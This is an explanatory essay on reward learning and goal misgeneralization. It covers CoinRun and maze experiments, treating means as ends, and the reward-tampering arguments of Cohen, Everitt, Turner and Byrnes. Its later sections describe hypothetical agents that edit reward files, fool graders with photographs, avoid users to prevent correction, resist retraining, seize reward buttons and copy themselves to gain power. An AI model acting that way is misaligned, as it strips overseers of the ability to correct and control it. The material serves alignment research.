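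Even a sign-tracker's interest in the lever falls short of care, because it depends on how well the lever has predicted food. In the experiment by Peterson and colleagues, the rats sought the lever itself, but they made less contact with it after food stopped following it.

### Mistaking a means for an end

An engineer can make the same confusion permanent by writing the value of a cue into the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do with an example that has only three states:

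- In the *common state* the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds at each step with a small probability *ε*, and then moves to the means.
- At the *means* the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
- At the *end* the reward is *M*, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving. A circuit takes an average of 1/*ε* steps in the common state, plus one at the means and one at the end, and earns *M* − 1. With *ε* = 0.01 and *M* = 100, the agent earns 99 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

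Suppose the engineer's reward function is correct except at the means, where it gives 5, a twentieth of *M*, instead of −1. Under this function, staying at the means earns 5 per step, while going round the circuit earns 5 + 100 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays at the means and gets the worst possible true reward.

The error is so costly because the agent can collect the small false reward at every step, but can collect the large true one only about once in a hundred. An extended version of the paper, which Marklund and colleagues posted in 2025, gives the exact tipping point. If the other two rewards are correct, the agent stays at the means once the reward there exceeds *εM*/(1 + *ε*). For *M* = 100:

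| Chance of leaving the common state (*ε*) | Average steps there per circuit | Best true reward per step | Reward at the means above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 9.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The rarer the end, the smaller the mistake that will trap the agent. If the end were easier to reach, with *ε* = 1/15 and *M* = 20, a mistake of a twentieth of *M* would make the means worth 1 per step. The circuit would earn 21 in 17 steps, or about 1.24 per step, so the mistake would be too small to trap the agent.

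Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by how far the faulty reward mixes the true reward *r* with the value function *V*. Apart from a change of scale or a constant, the faulty reward is

(1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*

where *β* is now the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. The means has a low reward but a very high value, because the end is one step away. With *ε* = 0.01 and *M* = 100, its value exceeds that of the common state by about 97. Even a small share of 97 outweighs the cost of 1, and a *β* of just over 2% is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent ends up at the means if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough.

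This confusion arises easily when a program learns the reward from people's choices. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the program assumes that they pick the one containing more reward. But people also consider what each clip is leading to. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. A person will prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure to one in which it moves away, though it reaches the treasure in neither. If people judge this way and every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, with enough data the learned reward is the value function, and *β* is 1. With *ε* = 0.01, the agent would then be trapped for any *M* above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

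Something like this happened to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The top rung was always available, but the agent could reach the end only once because finishing the level ended the game. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist with a similar fault. If its learned reward favoured getting a patient with a handwashing compulsion to resist washing for a minute, it might repeat that exercise forever, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward. Their proof covers only the three-state example, and they do not expect a real learned reward to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

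The agent on the ladder and the pigeon at the lit key both stay with something that normally leads to reward, but for different reasons. The pigeon's reward is sound, but its learned values guide its actions badly. The agent maximises its reward competently, but the reward itself is flawed. Better planning would therefore help the pigeon, but it would make the agent stay on the top rung more reliably.

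One remedy is to reward changes in value instead of value itself. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. The agent gains when it moves to a more valuable state, loses as much when it moves back, and earns nothing extra by standing still. Van Roy describes another remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state it ends in, and to learn the reward and the value separately. Both methods depend on good estimates. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied a learned reward that scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. An exact version leaves the best policy unchanged, but agents that maximised an approximate version did poorly in a range of simple tasks.

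## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents

In goal misgeneralization, every reward in training is correct, unlike the reward pursued by the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Touching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so an agent that sought the coin would have had the same training record as one that just ran right.

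The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

### What the coin test separates

Counting how often an agent reaches the coin understates this failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent touched the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent touched it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored nearly the same with an invisible coin as with a visible one. Langosco and colleagues made the same comparison and found that their agents missed the visible coin a little less often than the invisible one, so the visible coin may have attracted them slightly.

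Moving the coin can show whether the agent pursues the coin or the end of the level, but not whether it learned "go right" or "go to the wall". Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggested that it had learned "go right". They also found that the agent's policy and value function had learned different proxies, a direction and a location respectively. There may therefore be no single goal that an agent has learned to pursue.

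In CoinRun, a little variety in training largely prevents misgeneralization. It fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. But agents can also rely on a proxy even when it sometimes fails during training. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and these agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training, agents still used the corner as a guide, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

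Agents can also learn to treat a means as an end even when the reward is correct. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but each one destroyed the next monster that attacked. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so gathered fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, did not make this mistake.

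### An agent that follows its partner

Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce the failure. The agent that followed a misleading partner around coloured spheres is a more natural case, because its designers were trying to build an agent that could pick up new skills by watching others. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes how they trained it.

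At the start of each episode, the program chooses a random order for the spheres. The agent earns 1 point for visiting the correct next sphere and loses 1 for visiting a wrong one. The reverse order earns the same points, so with five spheres, an agent that guesses has a 1 in 12 chance of choosing a rewarded order. A scripted expert visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent earns nothing for following the expert, but following leads it to the right spheres.

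The designers made the expert vanish at times, so the agent had to remember the route. They also added a training signal that pushed the agent to keep track of the expert's position in its memory. Agents trained without this signal, or without an expert, failed to solve even part of the task.

In a small, flat world, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the expert, and then to remember the route after the expert had gone. Finally, it learned to work out the order by trial and error, so it no longer needed the expert. The designers wanted an agent that kept learning from others, so they made the worlds larger as it improved. This kept the expert useful, so the agent never reached the fourth phase.

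Shah and colleagues paired this more dependent kind of agent with a misleading partner that stayed throughout. The agent did far worse than one that moved at random. The designers propose training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns when to follow.

The agent resembles a gosling in that something built in directed its attention to one kind of object, following was its first social skill, and it kept following when following harmed it. But it never learned to recognise an individual. It followed scripted experts, recordings of human players and the misleading bot, which makes its behaviour closer to what Ainsworth called dependency than to attachment. When its partner vanished, it continued along the route, whereas a lost duckling would search for its partner. It also learned to follow because it earned points at the spheres, and in the small world its following faded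 once it could earn them alone, whereas a chick imprints without a food reward. The researchers had fixed the agent's network before the test, so losing points could not retrain it, although it could have used its memory to respond to the losses.

### Colour, shape and chance

When a goal object has several features, researchers can test which of them an agent has learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring the matching colour to the matching shape.

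Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation. The agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore drew clearer objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 new agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the mazes it trains on.

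Most of the agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green grid would also be drawn to a green line. In a version with a black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Much of what looked like a preference for colour or shape therefore depended on which grid the agent happened to use.

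Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what a training method usually produces.

### Brown and Young's mazes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. The agents moved through random 8-by-8 mazes, looking for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, every other step subtracted 0.1, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached its goal.

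Each goal combined one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), making 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents with an irrelevant second object in some mazes, for a total of 298.

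For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

Training did not require an agent to have consistent preferences between objects it had never seen together. To test whether agents had such preferences, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time. This shows that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, but the predictions are based on its other choices, not its training history.

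Averaging the scores by feature revealed several patterns:

- **Shape usually outweighed colour.** The cross was the strongest feature. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. There were exceptions, since an agent trained on a red diamond cared much more about red than about diamonds.
- **Early values persisted.** An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
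- **A shared feature suppressed a new one.** An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute it to their type of network, which tends to classify images by shape. But the thin line shown to the earlier agent often vanished from view, so how the objects were drawn probably matters too. Brown and Young also trained only one agent on each sequence of goals. The random seed made a large difference to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, so the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than the individual examples.

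### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten, the same as the number of features. It simulates, without training a network, how those ten numbers would change if the agent were learning to reach its goals.

The value of an object is

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

where *φ* lists the object's features, *w* is the list of ten numbers, and *S* is a table that sets how strongly training affects each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. When an agent faces objects *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that it reaches *a* first is

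e^*v*ₐ / (e^*v*ₐ + e^*v*ᵦ + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training, the method changes *w* in 100 small steps, each of which makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. When the goal is the only object in the maze, each step is proportional to

(1 − *τv*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*ᵀ*φ*

where *v* is now the goal's value, *p* is the predicted chance of reaching it, and *τ* allows for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. The steps shrink to nothing as *v* approaches 1/*τ*. The second stage then starts from the *w* that the first stage left behind.

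A simplified calculation shows how this produces the patterns. Suppose all values start at 0, training stops when the goal's value reaches 100, and features do not affect one another. Let the strengths be 9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, close to the fitted strengths. An agent trained on a red cross divides the 100 points in proportion to strength, so cross gets 67 and red gets 33. An agent trained on a red diamond gives 56 to red and 44 to diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, that goal is already worth 56, so only 44 points remain to be learned, with two-thirds going to cross and one-third to red.

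| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 56 | 0 | 44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 71 | 29 | 44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 71 | 67 | 29 |

The third agent values crosses less than half as much as the first agent does. It would slightly prefer a red diamond (115) to the red cross (100) it had most recently learned to find.

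The full method has 57 settings, which Brown and Young fitted once for all 298 agents. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, with lower numbers meaning better predictions, and compared the method with versions that left something out:

| Version | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Ignores effects of one feature on another | 0.177 |
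| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Guesses all outcomes equally | 0.368 |

Any method that only adds up the values of features would have a mismatch of at least 0.125, even if it were fitted separately to each agent's choices, so the full method is fairly close to that limit. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% excluding the outcome of reaching neither. Those figures come from the data used to fit the settings, but the mismatch rose only slightly, to 0.153, for agents left out of the fitting. A harder test was to fit the method only to agents with one stage of training and then predict the choices of agents with two. The mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that used only the last stage.

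### Blocking without a brain

If features do not affect one another, the method's steps have the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Both then use a single shared error, and a feature's strength takes the place of a cue's salience. Brown and Young note that their method therefore predicts blocking and overshadowing. The agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross shows partial blocking, with red as the earlier cue.

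Rats and maze agents can follow the same equation through different mechanisms. In some rats, the value of a lever depends on dopamine. In the maze agents, a training algorithm adjusts millions of connections, and no single part of the network has to represent the shared error. Brown and Young mention other possible causes of the suppression, including that networks tend to get worse at learning anything new as training goes on. This tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because the comparison agents had also been through a first stage of training, but with a goal that did not share the feature.

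The persistence of early values also looks like imprinting, but it doesn't require a sensitive period. An agent trained first on a blue diamond never encounters one while learning to find red crosses, so it can't learn that blue diamonds are no longer rewarded. Harlow's separation experiments didn't test extinction for the same reason, since the monkeys had no contact with their cloth mothers while separated. If the first stage were a sensitive period, reversing the order of two unrelated goals should change what the agent ends up valuing. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order unless the goals shared a feature, and the version of their method that ignored order performed almost as well as the full one.

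A closer comparison with chicks would add a third stage in which the agent lost points for reaching a blue diamond. The present experiments do not test whether the agent's preference would then disappear and later return without any reward, as a chick's first preference can.

### From mazes to language models

A sceptic could object that these small agents learned from images in toy mazes, whereas a language model first learns from a vast amount of text and can understand instructions. This is a fair objection to applying the detailed findings to language models. The strength of crosses is not evidence about a chatbot, and Brown and Young's method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The features relevant to a language model's goals are much harder to list, and their values may not add up in this way.

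Goal misgeneralization can also occur without images, in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples in which the computer asked for two unknown quantities before giving the answer. When then told to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?", even though the prompt said that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking a question first. Gopher dates from 2021, so this case does not show how common the problem is in current language models.

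Evidence from models trained in several stages is harder to interpret. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further on people's preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although it was supposed to be harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, where being informative did not conflict with being harmless. But the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the bad advice, in which case the failure was not goal misgeneralization.

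*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 Nature paper by Jan Betley and colleagues that Brown and Young cite, reports that further training on a narrow task can make a language model misaligned much more broadly. This supports the general idea that a model's behaviour depends on its whole training history. It does not establish that early values persist in language models as they did in the mazes, or that a familiar feature suppresses a new one.

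Researchers could test both effects by training copies of one language model to prefer, for example, answers that are brief and formal, and then answers that are brief and cautious. If blocking carries over, these copies should value caution less than copies whose first stage rewarded something unrelated. Researchers would need several random seeds, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work in which language models trained identically except for the seed also behaved differently in new situations.

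### How many requirements a learner must see

Adding variety to training helps only if it includes the difference that will matter later. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) try to make this problem precise. They build on *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs before success on them carries over to new examples of the same kind. Their version, *Aligned-PAC*, applies this question to whole requirements instead of single examples.

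A requirement consists of a way of scoring failure, a range of situations, and the highest acceptable average failure. For a CoinRun agent, one requirement could be to reach coins at the end of the level and another to reach coins in the middle. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call each requirement a "proxy" because it captures only one aspect of what the designers want. The learner is given a random sample of requirements, and the aim is to violate as few as possible of all the requirements that could have been sampled. Because each requirement has its own threshold, doing extra well on one cannot make up for failing another. For example, a self-driving car could not make up for hitting rare obstacles by imitating human drivers more closely on empty roads.

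Their firmest results concern checking a model after training. Suppose failure scores run from 0 to 1, and the designers want to detect any model that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. One of their theorems shows that 120 new requirements, each tested on 35 new examples (4,200 in all), are enough. A model that bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The designers must draw the requirements independently of the model, and they need a fresh set if they use the results to change the model.

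A second result concerns training a model to meet the requirements it has seen. The method trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements it fails, trains another, and so on. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. The guarantee rests on two strong assumptions:

- Some single model meets essentially every requirement with room to spare.
- Whatever the weights, training finds a model that is nearly the best possible for them.

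The number of rounds can also be very large. With 100 requirements and a usable margin of 0.1, the theorem's formula gives about 24,000 rounds for 95% confidence, and each round needs a trained model. Fewer rounds might work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Neither result establishes how many requirements a learner must see before it does well on the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open except in simple cases, such as a fixed, finite list of candidate models whose failures can be measured exactly. Even then, the usual bound is far too large to be useful. For a network the size of Brown and Young's, with each adjustable number stored in 32 bits, it would take about 21 billion requirements to guarantee that performance on the sample was within five percentage points of performance overall. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference.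 The gap reflects how little the theory so far captures about which goals a network tends to learn.

All these guarantees also depend on the collection the requirements are drawn from. If every requirement in the collection put the coin at the end of the level, an agent that only ran to the right would pass any number of tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it is testing.

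## When the source of reward becomes the goal

Any test that designers give an agent has to be scored, so passing it always comes with a good score. An agent that cared only about its score would therefore try to pass every test. For example, moving the coin in CoinRun cannot show whether an agent pursues the coin or the 10 points for reaching it, because reaching the coin earns the points wherever it is placed.

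### From the toy to the recorded number

Suppose a person now oversees the household robot's training. She watches the robot on a screen and presses a button when it has brought the child their toy. The button signals a grading program to write a 1 in a file that the training algorithm reads. The robot could come to care about any event in this chain: the child getting the toy, the overseer approving, the button going down or the 1 appearing in the file. The child getting the toy is the intended target, while the button and the grading program are part of the reward source.

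As long as nothing goes wrong, either all of these events happen or none of them does. Ten thousand deliveries would fit each candidate equally well. The candidates come apart only when something breaks the chain:

| What happens | Child has its toy | Overseer approves | Button goes down | File shows a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the toy while the screen is off | Yes | No | No | No |
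| The robot shows the overseer a convincing photograph | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A visitor leans on the button | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot edits the file | No | No | No | Yes |

Mistakes in training make the problem worse because they make the earlier events less reliable predictors of reward. Suppose that in 10,000 rounds the overseer approves of the wrong toy 100 times, and in another 10 rounds she knocks the button by accident. Whether the child has its toy then fails to predict the reward 110 times, and the overseer's approval fails to predict it 10 times. The number in the file always matches the reward because it is the reward. A gosling's innate detector creates the same bias, since its response matches "whatever sets off the detector" better than it matches "mother".

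However, the robot's model of the world matters as well as agreement with the reward. A robot can hardly make a file its target if its model doesn't include the file.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would work out the chain of events that produces its reward and come to pursue the later events in that chain. In the paper's example, mistaken approval is not a problem because a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect that reward.

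Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be the number on the box, or it could be the number that the camera sees. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions that lead from there to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
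2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is true.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward, whatever people did to stop it.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

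The first four assumptions lead the agent to run an experiment. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, suggests that the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The agent's reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that the reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

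The last two assumptions make this dangerous. Once the camera records a 1, the agent can still reduce the chance that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will interfere with it. Cohen's agent would put great effort into cutting that chance from one in a million to one in ten million, because its goal includes no point at which to stop. It would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

An invented example shows how the assumptions about planning, bias and lost reward work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step by improving the world, would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera's view, and gives up a total of 1 to run a test. If it assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of *q* and plans for its next *N* rewards, the test is worth running when 0.2*qN* is greater than 1. At a probability of 1%, it has to plan for more than 500 rewards, and at one in a billion, more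 than five billion. An agent that plans for only its next five rewards would not run the test even if it assigned the two hypotheses equal probability.

The assumption about bias is therefore crucial, and Cohen thinks it fails for some agents. A chess program can explain its rewards by supposing that they come from winning. A far more complicated explanation is that it is on a planet where a computer simulates the game and issues rewards that someone could interfere with. It is hard to see how the program could test this by moving pawns. But an agent that works with cameras and computers has to understand them anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to its model.

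An interviewer asked whether designers could teach the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and telling it that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that if they signalled this with a button, the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This is the disjunction problem again, because each correction leaves a slightly longer description that still fits. Cohen thinks designers might be able to make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and would like researchers to find out.

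Other remedies target other assumptions. A short-sighted agent has too little time to benefit from an experiment, though Cohen warns that an agent maximising the next hour's reward might stop the clock that ends the hour. An agent could also be sealed in a room with its operator and maximise only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it would gain nothing by affecting the outside world. A pessimistic agent would judge each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts, and so would avoid very new actions.

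The argument is about an idealised agent, and much simpler agents do not behave this way. The sphere-visiting agent, for example, did not respond to its losses. Cohen would count this as a limit on its abilities, since a more capable agent should notice when two explanations of its past rewards conflict and try to find out which is right.

### Changing the rule or the evidence

Covering the camera is only one way to interfere with a reward source. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the *reward function*, the rule that turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with the information the rule receives.

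An agent can tamper with its reward function by altering the function's program or output. Everitt and colleagues count the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains in a 1954 experiment as an example. If the function learns from people's feedback, the agent can also interfere with that feedback, for example by avoiding someone who would correct it. Editing the robot's file is the first kind of tampering, because it changes the reward function's output.

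By this definition, a robot that holds a photograph in front of the grader's camera is tampering with the input. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme case in which an agent could alter its own inputs in any way. Everitt and colleagues do not count specification gaming as tampering.

They illustrate tampering with the reward function in a small grid world. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

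*R* = *θ*_D × (diamonds in the area) + *θ*_R × (rocks in the area)

where *θ*_D and *θ*_R are each either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and not rocks, but the program starts with the two numbers the wrong way round. They switch to the right values if the agent visits a square that represents the user. The agent can also flip each number itself by standing on another square.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and they all fit in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues compare several designs, which would end up with these rewards per step:

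| How the agent chooses | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward by the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges the future by its present rule, and foresees that a new rule would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges the future by its present rule, and ignores the effect of a new one | Does not avoid the user, and collects the diamond after the correction | 1 | 1 |
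| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what she wants | Goes to the user at once and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that avoids the user protects its current rule because a later version of itself with a different rule would stop collecting rocks. It does not pursue a higher number for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues still count its behavior as tampering because it prevents a correction, and by the designers' standard it does even worse than the agent that flips the numbers.

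The two designs that collect the diamond also have weaknesses. An agent that ignores the effect of a new rule won't protect a good rule from accidental changes. An agent that treats corrections as evidence may dismiss a correct one if its designers gave it a poor model of how people behave. It might also seek more evidence in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

### Turner's objection

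Cohen's agent and the agent that flips both numbers try to maximise the reward they receive. Alex Turner, who also argued that genes cannot directly specify what an animal values, objects that training by reward changes an agent but need not make it want reward. He expects that if an agent doesn't come across its reward button early in training, it will already care about other things by the time it understands what the button does.

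Suppose the robot has cared for months about the child having its toy, and then it discovers the button. It may correctly predict that pressing the button would put a 1 in the file and make it more likely to press buttons in future. But it would judge this plan by what it cares about now, and a 1 in the file does not get the child its toy, so it might well keep away from the button.

If Turner is right, an agent may be less likely to seize the reward button in order to press it, but it might still interfere with the button to avoid being changed. A robot that had come to care about red things would have a reason to keep that goal, and it could do so by preventing the engineers from retraining it.

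In the interview, Cohen responded to the objection by describing an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, the agent has to learn what each game requires, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubted that an agent could become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it.

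This reply is persuasive about agents that have to learn their goals. But treating a score as evidence is different from wanting the score. A student can use exam marks to check how well she understands algebra, but she learns nothing from marks she has forged. An agent that used its score in this way would ignore a score it had altered. To do so, it would already have to favour the idea that the score is evidence of something else, and on Cohen and colleagues' account no observation can establish this. How strongly training would favour that idea remains in dispute, and neither side has measured it.

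The disagreement is also partly about wording. Cohen describes a chess program with an overwhelming bias as believing that reward comes from winning, while Turner's supporters would describe it as wanting to win. Cohen accepts that both describe the same program, but prefers the first because it emphasizes how strong the bias has to be.

The interviewers suggested humans as a possible counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people pursue this for its own sake. Cohen answered that natural selection is slow and works only through situations that actually occur, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a good model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations before they arise. That could correct an agent that pursues a proxy for reward, but only if some of the imagined situations are ones where pursuing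 the proxy earns less reward than pursuing reward itself.

### A visible button and a hidden one

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion to Turner's. He considers an agent that learns a model of the world and uses a value function to choose among plans, much as he thinks the brain does. He expects that if its designers connect the reward to a button on the wall, the agent will want them to press it.

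Byrnes recommends that the designers first let the agent learn about the world, for example from videos, and remove or weaken any competing source of reward, such as curiosity. The designers then press the button several times while the agent watches. A press is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward, so it is an easy target for credit assignment. A wish to be helpful would be much harder to teach this way, because helpfulness is abstract and no single visible event marks it.

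A few presses of the reward button should be enough to teach an agent to seek more of them. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, needed millions of rewards to play well, but Byrnes points out that a person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can work out how to book a table and which bus to take to go back. The agent already has a model of how the world works, so the rewards only have to teach it what to aim for.

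Designers could then offer to press the button in exchange for work. In Byrnes's example, they give the agent $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account and a year of checking finds that the agent broke no laws. He calls this a terrible plan because an agent capable enough to do very valuable work would eventually find it easier to take control of the button, or of the people who press it.

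In a passage that Byrnes quotes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a way to make seizing the reward less attractive. He imagines an AI that values secret codes it cannot forge. The first code gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. After two codes, only 0.01% is left to gain, so a long-term plan to obtain thousands more is hardly worth risking the next one. Byrnes thinks modern training could make an agent want such codes, but that they would be only slightly safer than a button on a wall.

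Byrnes also considers hiding the button. After the agent sends each email, its designers might pause it, read the email, choose a reward and restart it with that reward already in place. The agent would see no button and no approving face between sending the email and receiving the reward. Credit assignment would have to attach the value to something else, and the obvious candidate is sending a good email. He still expects such an agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

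Hiding the button also doesn't correct errors in the scoring. If the people who read the emails score flattering ones too highly, sending flattering emails will gain value whether or not the agent ever sees the button.

Turner's and Byrnes's positions are compatible if they apply to different learning algorithms. Byrnes agrees that reward works by changing the agent, and he stresses that telling the agent the button exists isn't enough to make it want the button, just as people don't become addicted to a drug by hearing about it. In his agent, reward changes a value function, which the agent uses to judge plans about anything it understands, including the button it has watched. A network that reward adjusts directly, and that never encounters the button, has much less opportunity to make the button its target and may learn only the behaviour that came before the reward.

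### From the button to the wire

An agent's desire for someone to press a button may change over time. Byrnes suggests that if the agent gained enough power, it might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. He does not think anyone can predict which, because the agent would choose its plan by applying its value function to situations unlike any it had experienced. The rewards it received afterwards would then change the value function again.

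The same process could shift the agent's target from the button to the wire behind it. During training, a press and a signal in the wire always occur together. If the agent learns about the press first, blocking should keep the wire from gaining any value as long as the two keep occurring together.

One exception could start the shift. Suppose an electrician tests the wire and the agent receives a reward without anyone pressing the button. The wire then gains value. If someone later presses the button while the wire is disconnected, no reward follows and the button loses value. After enough exceptions of both kinds, the wire would have all the value. More capable agents are more likely to encounter such exceptions because they understand more of the chain and can reach more of it.

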